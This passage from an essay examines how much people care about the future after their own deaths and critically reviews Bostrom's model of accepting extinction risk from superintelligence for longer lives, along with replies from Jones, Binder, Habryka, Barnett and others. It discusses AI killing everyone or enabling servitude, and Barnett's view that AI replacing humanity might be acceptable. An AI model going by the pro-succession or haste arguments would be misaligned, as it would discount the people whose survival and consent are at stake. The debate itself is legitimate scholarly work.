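These studies mostly offered money within months or a few years, when even most 80-year-olds expect to be alive. They also compared people born at different times, who differ in wealth and education. Huntington's disease provides a better test. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting this fatal condition. Symptoms usually appear in middle age, but a genetic test can show decades earlier whether someone carries the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned they carried it completed less education and job training than people who had faced the same risk and did not carry it. They were also less likely to be screened for cancer.

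People therefore do respond to a shorter expected life when an investment benefits only themselves, as Yaari described, and it makes sense that they do. Studies of climate change come closer to showing whether they also care less about what happens to others after their death, because much of the damage will fall on later generations.

### Age, children and concern about the climate

Older people worry somewhat less about climate change. In Gallup polls from 2015 to 2018, 70% of Americans aged 18 to 34 worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 56% of those aged 55 or over. A shorter remaining life could explain the gap, but so could differences in politics or schooling between generations.

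To separate these explanations, researchers need to follow the same people as they age. Milfont and colleagues (2021) did this with 56,513 New Zealanders between 2009 and 2018. Older generations were less convinced at the start that climate change is real and caused by humans, but belief rose at similar rates in every age group. If approaching death made people lose interest, belief should have risen more slowly among the old, or fallen. The study measured belief and not willingness to pay, so it does not rule out that approaching death makes people less willing to make sacrifices for the climate.

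Having children gives people a personal stake in a later period. A child born in 2026 would have about a 72% chance of reaching 2100 at current American death rates, and a grandchild born 30 years later could easily live into the 2130s. Thomas and colleagues (2018) used a long-running survey of British households to compare people's environmental attitudes and habits before and after their first child, and found little change overall. Parents became slightly less likely to do a few environmentally friendly things, and only those who were already very concerned about the environment showed a small increase in their wish to live more sustainably.

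Caring for a small child takes time and money, which could hide any increase in concern. Parents can also change their minds later, when the child is old enough to discuss the issue with them. In an experiment in North Carolina, Lawson and colleagues (2019) found that when schoolchildren took lessons on climate change designed to involve their families, their parents became more concerned than parents in a comparison group. The effect was largest among conservative parents and fathers.

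Parents' concern for their children can in principle extend well beyond their grandchildren's lifetimes. The economist Robert Barro (1974) modelled families in which parents care about their children's wellbeing, which in turn depends on how the grandchildren fare, and so on. If each generation gave the next 80% of the weight it gave itself, and generations were 30 years apart, the present generation would give people born 300 years from now a weight of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. This is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.7% a year, far below the average person's annual risk of death. Real parents are less consistent than those in Barro's model, but it shows that a family can care about the distant future even though its members are mortal.

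### Leaving something behind

Thinking about death may even make people care more about the future. The psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni argues that people want to leave a legacy because a lasting effect on others lets some part of them outlive their bodies. In *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012), she and three colleagues had some participants read about a fatal accident and others about an unrelated subject. The participants then decided how much of a $1,000 prize they would give to charity if they won it. Those who had read about the accident pledged an average of about $236 to a charity that helps future people and $80 to one that meets present needs. The other group pledged about $100 to the first charity and $258 to the second.

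The experiment was small, and a similar, classic finding has since failed to replicate. Twenty-one laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project tested whether reminders of death make people defend their own culture, and found no effect. That research concerned patriotism rather than legacies, but the failed replication is a good reason to doubt that a brief reminder of death has large effects.

Asking people directly about their legacy may work better. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) surveyed about 300 Americans on the environment and had some of them first write a short essay on how they wanted future generations to remember them. The essay writers expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment and donated more of a possible bonus to an environmental charity. The experiment measured only immediate effects, so it shows that people have a legacy motive that can be prompted, but not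 that this motive normally governs what they do.

People who want to leave a legacy also favour some futures over others. They may want their descendants, university or country to prosper, and may want credit for it. The wish to be remembered is therefore a stronger motive for founding museums than for reducing extinction risk. If a fund prevented an unknown pandemic in 2150, its founders would get no thanks because nobody would know what they had prevented.

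### How people judge extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent future generations from existing.

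Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity instead of 99%. They first found that most participants thought extinction was bad and that people should try to prevent it. They then asked about 1,000 Americans which difference was greater, and varied what they told each group.

| Version of the question | Share who saw the greater difference between 80% and 100% |
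|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills humans | 23% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% |
| Catastrophe sterilises humans without killing them | 47% |
| Participants are reminded of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors go on to build a very good long future | 77% |

Parfit correctly predicted that most people would disagree with him. Only 23% of participants who read the plain version agreed. But the other answers suggest that most people were not simply indifferent to the future. When nobody died, twice as many participants thought the final 20% made the greater difference, probably because they were no longer concentrating on the victims. More participants also gave this answer when the question was about zebras, which people tend to think of as a species more than as individuals. Telling people that the future would be very good had the largest effect.

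Asking people whether extinction is uniquely bad therefore partly measures what they imagine will be lost. Many may doubt that the future will be good, or may not think about it until prompted. But the last version of the question specifies a wonderful future, and it is easier to agree that losing it would be terrible than to pay to protect it. None of these results suggests that people judge humanity's future by their own mortality, since anyone who did would hardly care whether the survivors prospered.

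### Scheffler's afterlife conjecture

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks humanity's survival matters to living people in a more personal way. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after we die. His afterlife conjecture is that if people knew humanity would soon disappear, many would lose interest or confidence in much of what they now value, even if their own lives would be no shorter.

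Scheffler supports this with two thought experiments. In the doomsday scenario, you learn that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. He expects most people to react with grief and dismay. Someone searching for a cure for cancer would have little reason to continue if the cure would take longer than a lifetime to find. Having children, reforming institutions and preserving a tradition might seem pointless too. Even reading a novel or studying history might feel less worthwhile, though these activities have no obvious goal that the asteroid would stop people from reaching.

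The doomsday scenario also kills everyone we love who outlives us, which could account for much of the grief. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for 25 years. Nobody dies early, but everyone knows the last human will die within a century. Scheffler agrees with James that apathy and despair would be widespread.

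Scheffler compares the infertile world with the real one. In reality, too, everyone now alive will soon die, and most people live with that knowledge fairly calmly. The infertile world differs only in that no strangers will replace us. If people would find it so much harder to bear, then in some respects the existence of people they will never meet matters more to them than their own survival, or even the survival of everyone they know. Scheffler takes this to show that human selfishness has a limit most people overlook.

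Some philosophers doubt that so much would lose its value. In a reply published with the lectures, Harry Frankfurt argues that many things, such as listening to music or enjoying a friendship, are worth doing for their own sake and would still be worth doing if there were no future generations. Susan Wolf, who also replied, accepts that people might be devastated at first but thinks they could recover, since they could still comfort and care for one another. She also questions whether despair would be rational. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart, and we consider this silly. It is unclear why extinction in a century should make life pointless if extinction in billions of years does not.

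Mark Johnston (2014) raised a different problem in his review *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?* If each generation's lives have value only because another generation follows, the last generation's lives have none. The generation before it then depends on people whose lives are worthless, so its own lives are worthless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including ours. This would be a powerful objection to the claim that all value depends on the future, but Scheffler claims only that some of what we value does. Relief from pain, for example, would still matter to the last person alive.

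The conjecture is a prediction about psychology that no one can test by experiment. People's guesses about how they would feel may be wrong, since people often adapt to disasters better than they expect. One of the closest real cases is the end of the Crow people's way of life, which Jonathan Lear discusses in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow chief Plenty Coups said of the time after the buffalo disappeared that "after this nothing happened", which Lear interprets as the loss of the purposes that had given Crow actions their meaning. Plenty Coups nonetheless helped his people find new purposes. The case supports both Scheffler's view of the loss and Wolf's view of the recovery, although the Crow still had descendants to rebuild for.

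If Scheffler is even partly right, the person-affecting view gives humanity's survival more weight than a count of remaining life-years would suggest. The value of much of a 70-year-old's life's work can depend on whether humanity survives to 2060, even if they will not live to see it. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler adds that people love humanity itself and want to preserve what they value, so they have reasons to protect the future that don't depend on a duty to maximise the number of happy lives.

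It is less clear how long a future these reasons require. A cancer researcher needs humanity to last a few more generations, and a composer may hope for several centuries of listeners, but hardly anyone's projects depend on what happens in a million years. People's calm about the distant end of the universe suggests that their concern fades somewhere in between. The afterlife conjecture therefore gives living people a strong reason to want humanity to be default-alive in the this-century sense, but a much weaker reason to care whether it lasts indefinitely.

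## Whether short lives justify taking risks with AI

Superintelligence could kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing. Almost all people now alive will otherwise die within decades, so developing it may be a good gamble for them even if it is a bad one for humanity. Bostrom concludes that living people should often accept a high risk of extinction for the chance of much longer lives.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

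Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game that nobody has to play. Bostrom compares it instead to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might die during surgery, but without it they face a small risk of death every day and will probably die within months. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

Bostrom deliberately limits his argument to a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens or the moral status of digital minds. In reply to critics, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

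In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it they live another 40 years on average, and with it 1,400 years, unless it kills everyone at once. If x is the chance that it does, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 97%. The limit depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve life. If it raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

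The 97% figure is based on maximising average lifespan, which does not settle what risk people should accept. By that measure, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is better than a certain 40 years. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. People can also wait, an option the simplest model excludes.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

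Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. The delay that maximises average remaining life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the best number of years to wait.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the chance falls by 10% a year, r = −ln(0.9), or 0.105.
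- m₀ is a person's yearly hazard before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

1. p₀(m₀ + r) is 0.5 × 0.130, or 0.065.
2. m₀ − m₁ is 0.0243, so the expression in brackets is 2.68.
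3. The natural logarithm of 2.68 is 0.987. Dividing it by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years.
4. By then the risk has fallen to 50% × 0.9^9.4, or about 19%.

People should stop waiting once the launch risk falls to 19%, because another year would then do as much harm as good. The extra year would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss would also be about 2 points. Waiting 9.4 years raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of people die before the launch.

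The stopping point, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), does not depend on the starting risk. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes eight months to reach 19%. Both very fast and very slow progress in safety research favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

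Bostrom's constant 2.5% annual hazard overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At that rate, 21% of people would die within 9.4 years, whereas life tables suggest that about 7% of those now alive will die in the next ten. The stopping rule still works if the death rate changes, as long as m₀ is the rate at the time of launch. For people now alive, that rate should rise from about 0.7% a year to 1.1% in the early 2040s. With these rates, the best wait is about 16 years if the risk starts at 50%, and about 10 years instead of eight months if it starts at 20%. The risk at launch would then be 9% in the first case and 7% in the second. Even someone who cares only about the lifespans of living people therefore has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's examples suggest.

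### Impatience, caution and age

Bostrom tests how the best delay changes when people value their years differently. The table gives some of his results for a risk that falls by 10% a year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row before it.

| How people value their years | Risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
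| Value falls by 3% for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to those who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 3% is pure time preference, which makes people more cautious because most of the 1,400 expected years are far away. At that rate, those years are worth only about 33 years today and an ordinary remaining life is worth 18, so the limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%. Impatience can also make people less cautious if life after the launch would be much better, because they want it sooner.

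The last row allows for risk aversion. Bostrom measures the value of a person's total discounted, quality-adjusted years, x, as x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ = 0.26. Studies of how people trade length of life against risk support a γ of about 0.15 to 0.35. A higher γ makes a long life worth less compared with a short one, so people should wait longer, though the effect is modest in these examples.

Age matters much more. The stopping rule, applied to American death rates, gives very different answers at different ages for people who want only to maximise their own expected lifespan. The table assumes a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

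| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 28 years | 2.5% |
| 50 | about 14 years | 11% |
| 80 | about 3 years | 36% |

No single AI launch date can suit both a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. The 20-year-old's death rate is already roughly what Bostrom's model assumes after a successful launch, so they initially lose almost nothing by waiting. The 80-year-old's is far higher, so they cannot wait for the technology to become much safer.

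Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier date for superintelligence, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time left. One could object that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so the young should have priority and a longer wait would be justified. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want to live longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

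### A short pause at the end

Researchers may learn more about safety once they can study the actual system. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone can build superintelligence and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that.

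If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year for the five years it takes to build the system, it is about 30% when the system is finished. A pause of 1.3 years would cut it to 15%, a larger proportional reduction than in the previous five years. In Bostrom's model it is best to end the pause then, because later progress is too slow to justify the additional deaths during a longer pause. If people could also build the system faster, the best strategy in the model is often one Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which they speed up development to reach the productive pause sooner.

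Safety tests can improve on a fixed pause. In one version of the model, people do not know how dangerous the system is, but they test it repeatedly and launch once the results look good enough. In a scenario where building the system takes five years, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

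The recommendation to hurry and then pause depends on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. Companies racing each other might be unable to, and a fast first phase could leave them less time to agree on a pause. Bostrom acknowledges that a leading developer can pause alone only while its lead lasts, and that AI companies currently lead by months. He expects that governments could pause for longer, but with more side effects. For example, work could move to secret or military programmes, or computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or states could build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

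### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, the economist who modelled the Empty Planet, approached the same problem through economic growth. In a 2024 paper, he imagines an AI that society can switch on for a chosen number of years, T. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, explains the set-up. While the AI is on, the economy grows unusually fast but humanity runs a constant yearly risk of extinction. Once it is off, both the growth and the risk stop. Society chooses T to maximise

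e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c₀ is current consumption per person, and u is the wellbeing a person gets from a year at a given level of consumption. The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is how good life is for survivors. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, safety becomes more valuable as people get richer.

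Suppose that growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Society should then stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones also measures with a parameter γ:

- If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should run the AI for 40 years, accept a 33% risk of extinction, and become 55 times as rich.
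- If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption adds only a limited amount of wellbeing. Society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4.4% risk and consumption 57% higher.

Longer lives change this result because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. When γ is 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%. If AI also doubled people's remaining years, and they valued all years equally, the limit would rise to 57%. Bostrom notes that Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Most of the selfish case for taking large risks therefore depends on medical progress, and someone who expects AI to make people rich without extending their lives should be far more cautious.

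In a later paper (2025), Jones asks how much society should spend on making AI safer. He concludes that a risk of about 1% would justify spending roughly 2% of GDP, and compares this with what countries gave up to limit deaths from COVID-19. Selfish people have good reason to pay, because if a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption and people have 40 years left, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth 2.4 years of consumption to each of them. How much to spend then depends mainly on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. Bostrom's timing model leaves out this choice because it takes the pace of safety research as given, although faster research could reduce both the risk and the wait.

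### What people want besides a longer life

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Bostrom's paper that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit argued that the surgery analogy hides this, because a planner who maximises life-years decides for the patient.

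Bostrom replied that concern for family can favour either delay or speed, since a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might want an earlier one for hers. He thought AI could explain the world better than anyone can now. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in a separate, impersonal analysis, which he has not written. On who decides, he compared his calculations to information that helps a patient choose.

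The reply about families works for people who already exist, but concern for future generations does not cancel out in this way. People who have not been born cannot die during a delay, so anyone who cares about them has a reason to favour a later and safer launch.

Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One commenter recoded Bostrom's basic model to find the latest launch date acceptable to people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 to 19.6 years and the launch risk falls from 19% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to almost 11 years. Small changes in timing near the best date have little effect on living people's life expectancy, so a small sacrifice from them can make future generations much safer.

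Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a stronger objection, comparing a purely person-affecting analysis to advice for someone who is willing to kill others to avoid dying. He also pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity on very slim chances of immortality. In Bostrom's simplest model, people with 40 years left would accept an elixir with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 96% chance of killing everyone. More realistic assumptions about risk aversion and discounting would rule this out, but they would not answer Habryka's moral objection, because people would still be refusing the gamble only for their own sake.

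Bostrom answered that governments care far more about their present citizens than about possible people in the distant future, and often leave their successors with large debts. Habryka agreed that governments do not weigh both groups equally, but said that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. The evidence on concern for posterity supports Habryka's point that this concern is real, but does not show that it outweighs people's wish to save themselves and their parents.

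Another commenter used a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, yet anyone who cares about posterity should prefer it, because it leaves survivors. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technological progress is not. This defence of the model is fair, but it implies that life expectancy alone cannot justify a launch.

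### Taking the same gamble again

Some people who care mainly about the living would delay AI only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. Habryka argued that a society that consistently followed this rule would probably destroy itself. If it accepted a 1% risk every year in exchange for faster progress, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

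The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people who want to live for more than 1,000 years would not keep taking such risks. He expects AI to be the only major case where they must choose between longer lives and human control of the future, so they would face the choice once. He added that even the 1% rule supports far more caution than companies now show. He thinks the rule could justify delaying vastly superhuman AI by about ten years, while people used weaker, controlled systems for safety research and medicine.

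Bostrom's model supports Greenblatt's first point. The rule seems reasonable now because nearly 1% of people die each year. After a successful launch the death rate would be 0.07%, so the same reasoning would not justify taking a further 1% risk for a year's progress. The 63% figure would apply if the benefits kept failing to arrive. For example, companies might release a series of ever more powerful systems, each carrying a 1% risk and each expected to cure ageing but failing to do so.

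### Other ways to live longer

People may be able to live longer without superintelligence. One commenter, quetzal_rainbow, observed that Bostrom's argument works just as well for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If cryonics failed, the patients would be no worse off, and nobody else would be in danger.

Bostrom agreed that progress in brain preservation or longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thinks there is a decent chance existing preservation methods work, but hardly anyone uses them, partly because patients would be cut off from the lives they knew. Longevity medicine should attract more people, but it has advanced slowly.

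Preserving people at death or slowing ageing could change the best launch date considerably. If everyone were preserved at death, and each had an even chance of revival after a successful launch, the 9.4-year wait would grow to about 17 years. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them could expect to survive the wait. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and critics reasonably complained about this, since his main tables assume that none will happen.

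Some critics would rather spend the AI industry's research budget directly on longevity. Habryka, despite his other objections, doubts that this would work as well as developing AI, because humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress. It is uncertain which would work better, but a society can pursue both. Today's AI systems can also help medical researchers without the risks of superintelligence.

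### Bad outcomes that the average leaves out

In Bostrom's models, launching AI either kills everyone or gives people long, healthy lives. The commenter cousin_it thought that both Bostrom and his critics underestimated the chance of a third outcome, in which a few powerful people align AI with their own wishes and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another commenter answered that rulers with capable machines would have no economic use for servants. cousin_it replied that some people enjoy dominating others, whether or not they profit from it.

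Even a small chance of such an outcome can outweigh a large chance of a good one. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of leading to 1,400 years of misery, each year as bad as a good year is good. The acceptable risk of death in the now-or-never model then falls from 97% to 77%. If each year of misery were nine times as bad, no launch would be worthwhile. Nobody knows the right numbers, but Bostrom gets 97% only by assuming that the chance of misery is zero.

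A launch might also benefit only some people. If 3% of people received the new medicine and the rest still had 40 years, average remaining life would be about 81 years, and the simple rule would allow a risk of about 50%. Yet 97% of people would share the danger without gaining any years, so nearly everyone would have a selfish reason to oppose the launch. The argument therefore depends on some assurance that treatment would be widely available.

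A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a company could launch superintelligence without asking anyone else. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers should have informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He does not require everyone's consent because that would amount to a ban. He considers it elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He expects that most people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. Overriding them because a model predicts they would benefit would be paternalism, which he does not support.

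Haggstrom also calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" that lets him encourage haste while disowning the recommendation. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it before he writes the other half. Bostrom answered similar complaints by saying that philosophers routinely work out what follows from one view at a time, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. The method is legitimate, but parts of the paper read as general conclusions. For instance, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only if future generations do not count.

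A vote would not settle everything, because a majority of young, healthy people could impose a delay that left the old and sick to die. But there is still a strong objection to acting without any consent, particularly when the decision-makers would profit.

### Barnett's defence of haste

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, defends Bostrom's conclusion more firmly than Bostrom does. He argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress, and that opponents of AI tend to ignore this harm. He would say that a government harms a patient if it forcibly stops the development of a cure and the patient then dies of the disease. A critic replied that the disease causes the death, and that failing to provide a benefit differs from causing harm. This distinction affects who is to blame, but the patient dies either way, so anyone who proposes a delay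 should count those deaths against it.

Barnett also rejects the impersonal argument for delay. If every possible future person counts, he says, their numbers are so vast that the interests of everyone now alive barely matter, and he refuses to accept a moral theory with that result. One can agree with him and still give future people some weight, as did the commenter who asked for a 10% sacrifice, which would leave living people with 90% of their expected years.

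Barnett's most unusual argument is that extinction caused by AI might not destroy the value of the future. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own. If those systems were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian should count their wellbeing too. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but he thinks they also have strong reasons to want AI soon.

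Critics answer that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would value anything worthwhile, and people may reasonably want the future to contain things humans care about. Barnett replies that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could also be better than a human one. That may be a reason not to assume a future without humans would be worthless, but it is a poor reason to hurry, because waiting would give people time to learn more before making an irreversible change.

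Barnett acknowledges that his case depends largely on the risk being low. He thinks haste is the pragmatic choice for living people if the chance of extinction is below about 15%, and that delay makes sense if it is very high, such as above 50%. But the choice also depends on how fast the risk is falling. At the death rates that people now alive will face, a 15% risk that fell by 10% a year would justify waiting about eight years, even for those who care only about their own generation's lifespans.

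### How the baseline decides the answer

Someone who takes an impersonal view should compare the launch risk with the danger to humanity during the wait, not with the danger to each person. Damon Binder built a simple model of this choice in 2021, which Bostrom cites. Humanity faces a yearly background risk of extinction, λ, until it launches superintelligence. A successful launch ends that risk, and a failed one ends humanity. If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at rate r, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

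e^(−λt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

This chance is highest when the launch risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r). The result has almost the same form as Bostrom's stopping point, but uses humanity's hazard instead of a person's. The table compares the two for a launch risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Who faces the background risk | Yearly risk | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait from 50% | Wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
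| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years | 8 months |
| People now alive, at realistic death rates | 0.9–1.1% | 7–9% | 16 years | 10 years |
| Humanity, in a very dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 17 years | 8 years |
| Humanity, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 29 years |
| Humanity, high estimate of extinction risk without AI | 0.04% | 0.4% | 46 years | 37 years |
| Humanity, low estimate of extinction risk without AI | 0.001% | 0.01% | 78 years | 70 years |

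If humanity had a 1% chance of extinction every year, the two views would imply similar dates, because waiting would be about as dangerous for the species as for its members. But if humanity would probably survive this century without transformative AI, the views conflict. With a starting risk of 50%, the high estimate supports a wait of 46 years, during which nearly half of the people now alive would die. The safer humanity is without AI, the longer the wait the impersonal view supports, while the death rate of living people stays the same.

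Binder's model also shows why those who control AI might launch it too soon for everyone else. A government that feared a 1% yearly risk of its own destruction would launch when the AI risk fell to 9%, even if humanity should wait until it fell to 1%. A new safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity if it lowered the risk enough for such a government to launch, but not enough for the launch to be in humanity's interest.

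The longest waits in the table depend on safety research progressing steadily for many decades. If it stalled when the risk was still 5%, more waiting would only expose humanity to other dangers. Under Binder's model, launching would then be the better choice, because the model assumes a constant background risk that must eventually end humanity. That assumption fails if humanity is also default-alive in the indefinite sense. If humanity had a 99% chance of lasting survival without AI, the impersonal aim of avoiding extinction would rule out launching at a 5% risk, however long humanity had waited.
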